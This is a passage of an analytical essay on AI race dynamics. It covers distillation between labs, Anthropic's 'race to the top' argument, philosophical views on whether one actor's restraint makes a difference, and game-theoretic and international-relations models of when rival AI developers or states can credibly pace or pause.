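The clearest way a leader speeds up its rivals is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, The Decoder reported. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Mowshowitz, discussing an earlier Kimi model in the July 2026 post *On Kimi K3*, judged that distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it.

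If distillation matters much, each new American model helps Chinese developers build their next one, which partly limits the American lead. A pause in American releases would then slow China down as well. A company that kept developing models in secret without releasing them would also slow China down, but it would not gain any time for safety work.

Leaders can also speed up rivals without giving them anything to copy. A successful release shows that a method works, attracts investment to the whole industry and frightens competitors into releasing sooner. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He doesn't say by how much, and nobody seems to have measured it. Gan's model can't provide an estimate, because it assumes the strength of the competition. Without a measurement, a developer can't know whether the first or second row of the table describes its situation.

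### The race to the top

Anthropic's main reason for staying in the race is that a company at the frontier can make its competitors safer. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible and giving other companies a reason to adopt them, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they have to compete with it for staff who care about safety. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

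If the rival in the worked example became as careful as the careful developer, staying would be the safer choice as long as competition added less than 10 points of risk, twice the original limit. Influence can therefore justify staying even if staying speeds things up somewhat. However, Amodei's evidence for that influence is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. That is evidence of sincerity, but a sincere company can still do more to speed up its rivals than to make them careful.

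The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to start a race to the top on standards, and that it draws other companies into both races. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the race to the top justifies the race to superintelligence. He also worries that applicants say they care about a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about what recruits value.

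Mowshowitz's best point is that a company can lead by example from second place. Amodei agrees this works to some extent, though less powerfully. Suppose the careful developer in the example slows down, so that its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to 30% and its presence adds 2 points to each risk instead of 10. The overall risk is then 19%, compared with 25% if it races at full speed and 20% if it leaves. People who argue that "others will build it anyway" usually miss this option because they compare racing only with giving up.

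Some of Anthropic's own staff doubt the strategy. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 because he thought that the company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", Axios reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. But he stayed at the company, so the two seem to have agreed about much of the danger but not about what one person should do about it.

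### The chemical weapons scientist

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist wishes nobody did this work but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer or a gas chamber supervisor at Bergen-Belsen could offer the same excuse. Few people would accept it from them, but it is hard to refute if, like Glover, one judges actions by their consequences.

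Glover separates acts that make no difference from acts whose effects are too small to notice. He imagines 100 armed bandits raiding a village and each taking one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. The same reasoning applies to a company that brings a dangerous technology forward by a week, because many such weeks can add up to a year even though nobody may be able to detect any one of them.

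When one person's choice doesn't change the main outcome, Glover looks at its side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do useful research instead, while the person who takes the job might not have done any otherwise. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work slightly less respectable, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he has to keep deceiving people, which may damage his honesty elsewhere. Small effects can also build on each other, as when each sale of a falling currency persuades more people to sell. Resignations from AI companies might spread like this, though one resignation and one sympathetic colleague are weak evidence that they do.

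Glover admits that side effects do not always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job. Glover also does not think it helps to ask "what if everyone did that?". The question gives the same answer as before if it includes the fact that somebody else would take the job, and it can lead to disaster if it leaves that fact out. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because the world would be better if everyone did, and then be destroyed because nobody else had.

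Other philosophers think that who does the harm also matters. Bernard Williams imagined a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to free nineteen if the traveller shoots one himself. Williams did not think it obvious that the traveller should accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. A company that leaves the race to avoid causing the disaster itself reasons similarly. Glover replies that other people may suffer when someone refuses to do harm himself, and in this case nineteen more people would die. He adds that one can admire a person's character without thinking they chose correctly.

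Derek Parfit gave a different answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference alone, yet together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself. This fits a race between companies well, because each can say that its own departure would change nothing, even though the race would end if they all left. Parfit's argument gives them a strong reason to seek joint restraint, but it does not show that one company would make anybody safer by stopping while the others continued.

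Letting people judge their own case is also dangerous. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, describes the worry that people who accepted Glover's view would rationalise terrible behaviour by telling themselves it made no difference. Glover thinks a moral view can be correct even if it would be better for few people to know about it. That does little to reduce the danger when the people applying the view run companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars and outsiders can't check their estimates of what would happen without them.

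### What one party can achieve alone

A party can make a technology safer even if others still build it. It can remove its own system as a source of danger, stop pushing its rivals to hurry, and stop giving them models to copy. It can also use its leadership to try out precautions that regulators might later require of everyone.

The delay that restraint creates depends on what is restrained. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If it kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland would expect delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's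 six-week delay to a training run creates a much shorter delay, perhaps two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty.

Lifland would go further. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Such a pause risks at most the American lead, and the United States can end it before losing that lead, so it is much less exposed than Glover's country that disarms alone. The argument that others will build it anyway is therefore a better objection to leaving the race for good than to pausing for a few months to find out whether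 they would.

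## When does self-interest alone sustain mutual restraint?

Two rivals that would race if they met only once may hold back if they expect to keep meeting, because each can punish the other later. In the worked example with a 20% risk of disaster, a company gets 72 for racing alone, 50 if both hold back and 32 if both race. Suppose the companies compete for a new prize every year, and each holds back until the other races, then races every year after that. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

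A company that keeps to the rule gets 50 a year. A company that breaks it gets 72 once and 32 in every later year. If $\delta$ is the yearly discount factor, keeping to the rule is at least as good when

$$\frac{50}{1-\delta} \ge 72 + \frac{32\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, if } \delta \ge \frac{72-50}{72-32} = 0.55.$$

So a company that would rather have 100 million dollars next year than 55 million today has enough reason to hold back, even without a law or regulator. But it may still race. If each company expects the other to race every year, neither gains by stopping, so permanent racing is also an equilibrium.

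The threat works better when racing is more dangerous, because mutual racing is then a worse punishment and racing alone is less tempting. The discount factor the companies need falls from 0.77 at a 10% risk to 0.34 at 30% and 0.11 at 40%. If a disaster also wiped out every later year's prize, the discount factor needed at a 20% risk would fall from 0.55 to about 0.42.

### Hidden breaches, last rounds and decisive leads

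The calculation above assumes that the rival notices a breach after one year. If the detection lag is $k$ years, the company that breaks the rule collects 72 in each of those years before the punishment starts. Restraint then requires

$$72(1-\delta^k) + 32\,\delta^k \le 50, \quad \text{that is, } \delta^k \ge 0.55.$$

The company needs a discount factor of 0.74 if the lag is two years and 0.86 if it is four. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would keep to the rule as long as its rival could catch it cheating within five years. This limit is generous because the calculation assumes that each year is a new contest in which last year's cheating gives no head start.

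If both companies know which year will be the last, the threat of punishment disappears. Nobody can punish a breach in the final year, so both race in it. Both can work this out a year earlier, so restraint in the second-to-last year earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first year. An uncertain ending weakens the threat less. If the race has a 10% chance of ending each year, a discount factor of 0.9 is effectively 0.81. The collapse of restraint under a known ending also depends on the game being a prisoner's dilemma. At a 50% risk of disaster, mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in a single round, so it can survive a known ending.

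A decisive lead has much the same effect as a last round. Suppose there is a chance $z$ that one year of racing while its rival holds back puts a company so far ahead that the rival can never respond, and the company then gets 72 a year for good. The condition for mutual restraint becomes $\delta(1-z) \ge 0.55$. If $z$ is above 45%, no amount of patience is enough to sustain restraint. A developer that expects its next model to take over AI research may well think it is in this position.

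### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk said they supported it. Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh asked in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* whether firms that care only about profit could pace themselves without government intervention. Unlike the repeated game, their model includes leads that last and a danger that depends on how far the technology is ahead of the work on making it safe.

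Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability, $A_i$, is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed $g$, somewhere between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. It stands for progress in alignment research or in society's preparations. Let $D$ be the distance of the frontier above the threshold. The hazard, which is the rate at which disaster arrives, is

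$$\lambda(D) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D \le 0, \\ \lambda_0 + \phi(D) & \text{if } D > 0, \end{cases}$$

where $\phi$ never falls as $D$ rises. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then firm $i$ earns profit at the rate

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}, \quad \text{with } \alpha > \beta > 0.$$

$\alpha$ measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and $\beta$ measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a firm that gains one unit of capability while its rival stands still multiplies its profit by about 7.4. If both gain one unit, each multiplies its profit by about 2.7.

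In this model, pacing means moving along the threshold at speed $g$, which carries no risk. Suppose first that the hazard is a constant $\lambda$ anywhere above the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, and they face the hazard $\lambda$. Joint pacing is therefore worth more to them if

$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

Now take a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. Slowing to speed $g$ costs this firm $(1-g)\alpha$ in profit growth, because the rival's progress hurts it equally either way. Since the firm is ahead, slowing also keeps the frontier at the threshold and removes the risk until the rival catches up. Slowing is worthwhile if

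$$\lambda > (1-g)\alpha.$$

If the hazard rises with distance, the same two cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make endless racing worth as much as it is under the rising hazard. The cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions.

| Effective hazard | With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $g = 0.5$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not |
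| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both are equilibria |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless is not |

If the unit of time is a year, a hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster in a year of racing, and a hazard of 1 means 63%. These parameters are illustrations, not estimates, but they show how much danger a firm may accept if a disaster costs it only its own future profits.

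Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with an effective hazard of 0.9. One firm is on the safety threshold with a small lead, and its rival will race forever. If the leader paces until the rival draws level and then races, it gets 0.3396 for each unit of its current yearly profit. Racing immediately yields 0.3448, so it races, although it would get about 0.37 by slowing if the rival then joined it in pacing. Given these payoffs, the leader's trust threshold is only about 17%, because it would lose very little by slowing compared with what it might gain.

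Under pacing in this model, the laggard races until it catches up, while the leader waits for the laggard or for the safety threshold. If the frontier is too far above the threshold, both firms prefer to keep racing, because a pause would mean a long period of danger with no growth. At a constant hazard of 0.9 and the paper's discount rate of 3, two firms that are level will pause only if safety can catch up within about six weeks. That discount rate makes a dollar next year worth about five cents today, so the firms in the model are far more impatient than real companies. Halving the rate extends the limit to about fifteen weeks. At either rate, pacing is easier to start before the technology has got far ahead of the safety threshold.

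### Why greater danger can make restraint easier

A higher hazard lowers the value of racing but doesn't change the value of pacing, because firms that stay on the threshold face no risk. This enlarges the region where pacing is an equilibrium and shrinks the region where racing is. Greater patience and faster safety progress have the same effect. When $g$ is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing then gains little over pacing.

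This is nearly the opposite of Tan's conclusion that a worse disaster deters nobody. The conclusions differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can both reach a safe alternative.

This is no reason to welcome the danger, because between the cutoffs a rise in the hazard doesn't move firms from racing to pacing. If they are already racing, it only makes disaster more likely. Fudenberg and Koh also find that when the hazard increases steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

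Cooperation that suits the firms may not be safe either. For some hazards between the cutoffs, sufficiently patient firms can both do better than pacing by taking turns pushing past the safety threshold. Each tolerates the other's risky turn because its own comes later.

### How long can a firm hide its progress?

AI companies often have models that they haven't released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag $L$, the time before a new capability earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead of $(1-g)L$ before the rival sees anything. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap if both move at full speed. The yearly contest left out this lasting head start.

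Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at every lag. If the hazard never reaches the upper cutoff, pacing survives up to a longest lag, $L^*$, at which secret racing is worth exactly as much as honest pacing. For a constant hazard $\lambda$, their formula for the value of secret racing reduces to

$$B(L) = \frac{1-e^{-mL}}{m} + \frac{e^{-mL}}{r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta}, \quad \text{where } m = r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta g$$

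and $r$ is the discount rate. The first term is the profit from racing while the rival still paces, and the second is the profit after the rival responds. Setting $B(L)$ equal to the value of pacing, $1/(r-g(\alpha-\beta))$, gives the longest lags below, again with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $g = 0.5$ and $r = 3$.

| Hazard | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
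|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45% | 1 month |
| 0.7 | 50% | 2.4 months |
| 0.8 | 55% | 4.2 months |
| 0.9 | 59% | 7.3 months |
| 1 or more | 63% or more | Any lag |

Patience helps here too. At a hazard of 0.9, halving the discount rate raises the limit from about seven months to seventeen. Firms can also shorten the lag, for example by letting an outside evaluator report on their unreleased systems. In this model, a firm that wants its rival to pace has a selfish reason to reveal its own progress.

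Two countries face a similar limit, but theirs can tighten while both comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. If the laggard breaks the pause, the leader at first has about 12 months to discover this and restart before being overtaken, because the laggard learns less from the leader as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the laggard could catch up in 8.6 months after one year of full compliance and in 5.7 months after two, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

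Gan's countries get 3.2 from a breakout that the rival doesn't answer, 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while the rival advances. The threat of a race deters a breakout if the chance of discovering it in time is at least

$$\frac{3.2-2.5}{3.2-1} \approx 32\%.$$

The 32% threshold is the same fraction as in the repeated game, with the chance of discovery in place of the discount factor. A country that cheated anyway would still go undetected 68% of the time. As the time available shrinks, keeping the chance of discovery at 32% takes more and more monitoring. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring exceeds what the countries gain from the pause after about 19 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it prevents the pause from starting. All these payoffs and costs are invented, so the exact durations matter less than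 the direction of change.

Closely matched countries have even less time. If the laggard had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

Gan also finds that too much danger can undermine a pause by weakening the threat to resume racing. In one version, a renewed race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and the leader would rather let the laggard advance than restart. No amount of monitoring then deters a breakout, because the leader's threat to restart is empty. After about six months of safety research, the race is survivable enough to make the threat believable. At the original price of monitoring, the pause can then last only until the tenth month, when deterrence becomes too expensive. Fudenberg and Koh's firms avoid this problem in their most dangerous region, because each fears the danger enough to pace even if nobody threatens it.

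### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again, and the risk disappears once both firms have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm sees the other's stop immediately, the firms cannot race forever. At some point the hazard outweighs the extra profit from carrying on, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will follow at once, so neither goes further. In the other model, a firm that slows can speed up again, so slowing down does not commit it to staying slow, and racing remains an equilibrium at hazards that would also support pacing.

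Endless racing can become an equilibrium again if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Until the news arrives, the stopped firm's technology stands still while its rival's keeps improving, and the danger continues. In the paper's example, mutual stopping is worth 10 and endless racing about 1.2, both relative to current profit. A disaster takes one unit of time on average while anyone is still racing, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average. Because mutual stopping is worth so much more than endless racing, stopping first is worthwhile even if the rival has only about a 6% chance of finding out before disaster strikes. In a less dangerous race, news would have to arrive faster for stopping first to be worthwhile.

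Even when news travels fast enough to rule out endless racing, each firm would prefer to stop second. The firms may hold out against each other, but only briefly, because the one that outlasts its rival gains only the small amount it can earn before it learns that the rival has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be a committed racer. With an average lag of two units of time, their formulas give three ranges:

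- If a firm sees less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, everyone races forever.
- Between 9% and 17%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria.
- Above 17%, two willing firms are unlikely to race forever, and at 50% the chance that they do is at most about 4%.

When trust is low, faster news of a rival's stop can make mutual restraint harder to sustain. A firm that expects to hear quickly loses little by racing on until the news arrives, so it has less reason to stop at the agreed moment. If both firms reason this way, neither stops. When trust is about 8%, the equilibrium in which both stop together disappears once the average lag falls below 2.3 units, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56 units. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine restraint even though a large improvement would restore it, but this happens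 only when trust is so low that an agreement would be doubtful anyway.

The helpful effect of danger also depends on the danger ending when firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher level of risk prolongs the race if the systems firms have already built remain dangerous after everyone stops. Suppose a firm discounts the future at 5% a year, and its next advance would raise profits by 10% but add one percentage point to a permanent yearly hazard. If the hazard is now 1%, the extra danger cuts the value of the firm's future profits by about 14%, so the firm stops. If the hazard is already 20%, the extra danger cuts that value by only about 4%, so the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this having "nothing left to lose". AI could fit this case if companies have released models that nobody can recall.

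### Short races and long ones

These parties all calculate what serves them best. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead study which habits would spread if developers imitated whoever was doing best. In their model, pairs of players drawn from a population of 100 race toward a prize of 10,000. A player that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast and avoids a small cost each round, but it risks losing everything. Players can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

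In a race of 100 rounds, the prize matters far more than the 4 points that the market pays out each round. Ignoring those smaller payments, two safe players share the prize, and so do two unsafe ones, but the unsafe pair finishes $s$ times as fast and keeps the prize with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is the risk. Safety is better for both if $s(1-p) < 1$, which means a risk above

$$1 - \frac{1}{s} \approx 33\%.$$

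Unsafe play nevertheless keeps spreading until the risk reaches a much higher level. A safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player, if it avoids disaster, gets the whole prize against a safe player and half of it against another unsafe one. That is three times as much in total, and it arrives $s$ times as fast. Safe play spreads more readily only if the risk is above

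$$1 - \frac{1}{3s} \approx 78\%.$$

Between 33% and 78%, everyone would do better if all were safe, yet unsafe habits take over. Adding players that copy their rival's last move doesn't change these limits. These players start retaliating only in the second round, when their rival already has a decisive lead, so they never win the prize.

In a race of a million rounds, the prize matters little compared with the income from each round. Safe players and copiers then take over at a 60% risk, a level at which unsafe play dominates the short race. The copiers do especially well when outsiders rarely catch unsafe players. Han and colleagues add that at low risks, players in a long race can be too cautious for their own good, so a rule that helps in a short race could do harm in a long one. However, their measure of welfare counts only the players' gains, and in the main version of their model a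 disaster hurts only the player that caused it.

### How far do the assumptions hold?

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two firms. With more than two, the firms in *Racing to Ruin* would still stop if they could observe one another immediately, because each could count on those remaining to follow it. In the imitation model, however, Han and colleagues find that the range of risks in which safe habits win disappears in a short race between several teams, because a larger group is more likely to include one unsafe team, which wins the race.

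Inequality between competitors may offset this. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) repeats the imitation model on networks. Placing the players on a grid, where each competes with its four neighbours, changes almost nothing. But if a few players compete with very many others and most compete with only a few, unsafe play becomes much rarer. A regulator could then focus on the well-connected minority and influence the rest through it. This result seems more relevant to the AI industry as a whole than to its frontier, where a handful of similar companies all compete with one another.

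The assumption that firms care only about profit makes restraint look harder than it may be, as Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge. Suppose the hazard is constant and a firm counts the harm to other people as $k$ times the loss of its own future profits. The lower cutoff then falls to

$$\frac{(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)}{1+k}.$$

With $k = 9$ and the earlier numbers, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so joint pacing would be worthwhile once the yearly chance of disaster reached 5%, rather than 39%. Executives who mean what they say about the danger could therefore sustain restraint at risks that executives who care only about profit would accept.

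The assumption that a disaster ends both firms' profits is too favourable to restraint. It fits the loss of control over a superintelligence, but it is less accurate for harms such as an attack by a customer that kills many people but leaves the industry in business. If each disaster destroyed only half of both firms' profits, the hazard would have to be twice as high for pacing to be worthwhile.

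Two firms that disagree about the hazard may believe they are in different regions. As in the worked example, a firm that sees little danger will race, and its rival will usually race too. With the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, a rival that put the chance of disaster in a year of racing above 63% would still slow down while it was ahead, but only until the other firm caught up. After that, the other firm's progress would determine the danger for both.

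No one can see the safety threshold either. Two firms might agree to pace and agree about the danger of passing the threshold, but disagree about where it is. A firm that thinks the threshold is still some way ahead would continue at full speed and believe it was keeping the agreement. Its rival would see a breach and, under a grim trigger strategy, race from then on.

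## What makes a rival's promise credible?

A promise is a credible commitment if its maker will still have reason to keep it when the time comes. Suppose a leader asks a laggard to stop developing a technology and promises it a share of the profits in return. Once the laggard has been idle for long enough, it can't catch up, and the leader can keep all the profits. The laggard foresees this, so it keeps racing, even though both would have been better off with the deal.

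Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this a commitment problem and uses it to explain why states fight wars that leave both of them worse off. One state expects to be weaker later, and it fights now because it fears the peace terms it would then have to accept. This can happen even when the states understand each other perfectly and neither is especially greedy, whereas in the security dilemma each side is unsure what the other wants.

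### How a good bargain breaks down

Suppose a technology will yield 100 a year for two parties to divide. If they race, they waste 10 of it, and the laggard has a 30% chance of winning the remaining 90. Racing is therefore worth 27 a year to the laggard and 63 to the leader, and both would prefer any split that gave the laggard between 27 and 37 over racing.

Now suppose that a year's pause would cut the laggard's chance of winning to 5%. After the pause, the leader could expect 85.5 a year from racing and would accept no less, which leaves the laggard at most 14.5 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, racing now is worth 270 in total to the laggard. Stopping is worth at most 230.5, even if the laggard gets the whole 100 in the first year and 14.5 a year after that, so it races. If the pause cut its chance only to 15%, stopping could be worth up to 311.5, and the two could make a deal.

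Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be what the leader and the laggard can each secure now by fighting (or here, racing), $M_1'$ what the leader could secure a period later, $B$ the total value to be divided and $\delta$ the discount factor. A bargain is impossible if

$$\delta M_1' - M_1 > B - (M_1 + M_2).$$

The left side is how much stronger the leader becomes, and the right side is how much the two rivals save by not fighting. In the example, the left side is 139.5 and the right side is 100. Powell concludes that promises between rivals fail because of large, rapid shifts in power.

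Fearon's historical example is Russia, whose growing army alarmed Germany and Austria before the First World War. Russia might have reassured them by promising never to use its future strength against Austria's interests in the Balkans, but the promise would not have been credible, because a stronger Russia would have had a strong incentive to push harder there and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

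Superintelligence could shift power between states faster than any army could. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of war shortly before one state builds superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise its adversaries not to abuse a decisive advantage. This looks very difficult if the adversaries are sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and abuse it. If they have doubts, which the paper considers more realistic, even imperfect reassurance might keep them from attacking first.

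Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power so far. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will not let any country safely invade or coerce a rival with well-prepared nuclear forces. If he is right, the United States and China have more room for a bargain than the parties in the example. In the same collection, Karl Mueller cautions that a leader who wrongly expects to lose everything may still attack. Companies have no equivalent of nuclear weapons, so a company that falls behind may have nothing left to bargain with.

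### Costly signals

In Fearon's bargaining model, a statement that a state can make without risk or sacrifice has no effect, because every state would say whatever got it the best deal. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

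A costly signal works only if a party with other intentions would not send it, and expense alone doesn't guarantee this. In the race for a prize of 100, a company that puts the risk of disaster at 50% might sincerely want both sides to hold back. Persuading its rival to do so would raise its payoff from 12.5 to 50, a gain of 37.5. A company that puts the risk at 20% and plans to race regardless would gain more from the same persuasion, because its payoff would rise by 40, from 32 to 72. If each could persuade the rival by giving away 30, both would do it, and the rival would learn nothing. Selling half its AI chips would be better evidence of restraint, since a company that planned to race would need them much more.

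Most of Fearon's examples, such as mobilising troops, signal a willingness to fight. These signals can be convincing, but they also bring war closer. A government that builds data centres to show it would respond to cheating has the same problem, because it would need the same data centres to race.

### Self-binding

A party can also make its promise believable by giving up the freedom to break it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling noted that one of a corporation's legal privileges is the right to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract.

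Self-binding works if the rival can see it, the party can't undo it before the rival has time to respond, and the penalty for racing outweighs the gain. At a 50% risk of disaster, a company that holds back while its rival races gets 5 instead of the 12.5 it would get by racing too. If it would forfeit more than 7.5 by racing, restraint is its best choice whatever its rival does. But a government that values falling behind at -100 would need to forfeit more than 112.5, which is more than the whole prize. Katzke and Futerman think that no realistic commitment between states could be strong enough when survival is at stake, and they give a public statement as an example of a relatively weak one.

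AI might make some promises easier to keep. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that an AI system could commit to erasing private information, which people cannot forget on demand. AI agents could also carry out agreements with complicated conditions. The paper warns that the power to make commitments can also be used for harm, since a company in a game of Chicken could use it to commit to racing.

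### Small steps

Two rivals who don't trust each other enough for a long pause may still manage a short one. If a company would lose 7.5 by holding back alone for a whole race, it might lose only 0.75 by holding back alone for the first tenth, provided that it notices its rival racing and responds at once. Each short pause they complete also gives the rivals some evidence about each other before they risk more.

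Conceding in small steps fails when one step changes the balance of power too much. In a model by Fearon that Powell discusses, two states bargain over territory, and each piece of land makes its owner stronger. If power shifts smoothly, the weaker state makes a series of small concessions and the two never fight. But if one piece contains a mountain pass that greatly improves its owner's chance of winning, the weaker state may fight to keep it. In Powell's version, where fighting destroys a fraction $d$ of what is at stake, the chance of winning must jump by at least $d/(1-d)$ to guarantee a war, or about 11 percentage points if fighting destroys a tenth.

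In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a costly war that both had wanted to avoid. AI companies might face a similar problem as they get closer to automating AI research. After years of trading one-month pauses, they could find that a single month is enough for one of them to pull decisively ahead.

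### Conditional promises

If two parties each promise to hold back only once the other has, one of them has to go first. Whether that is safe depends on whether the other then does better by holding back or by racing. In the worked example, a company does better by following a rival that holds back when the risk of disaster is 50%, but does better by racing when the risk is 20%. At the lower risk, its promise to follow is not credible unless something else makes racing less attractive.

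Katzke and Futerman model the race to superintelligence as a stag hunt, and therefore argue that a credible promise by one side to cooperate if the other does would be enough to get the other to cooperate. The promise is credible only if the rival believes that both the promise and the incentives behind it are real.

Parties can avoid having one of them go first by agreeing that their promises will all take effect at the same time, once everyone has signed. But this gives every required signatory a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Several of them, including the United States and China, had not done so nearly thirty years later.

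### Outside enforcement

Fearon compares states to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Neither can credibly promise peace. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because a gunslinger who is shot in the back can't retaliate. A sheriff would solve the problem by punishing whoever shot first.

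*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that a company can't credibly promise to maintain its safety standards without an outside enforcer. Regulators can fill that role, but the expected punishment has to exceed the gain from cheating. At a 20% risk of disaster, a company gains 22 units by racing against a restrained rival, so if a regulator catches half of all breaches, the fine must be above 44 units.

A law that backs a promise also has to last as long as the promise. A 2023 US executive order required companies building powerful AI models to share safety information with the government, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. A company that had relied on the order to restrain its rivals would have been protected for little more than a year.

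### Payments and shared technology

A leader could offer to pay a laggard to stop. If it pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If it pays in instalments, the laggard falls further behind every year until the leader has no reason to keep paying. Expecting this, the laggard would rejoin the race shortly before the payments ended. The leader would therefore stop paying a little earlier, and the laggard would rejoin earlier still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so the deal would fail from the start.

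A stronger party can instead give away some of the sources of its strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) applies a similar idea to technology races. The laggard gives up its pursuit of the most powerful technology, and the leader shares other discoveries that it has already tested. This keeps the laggard close enough behind that its threat to resume racing stays credible.

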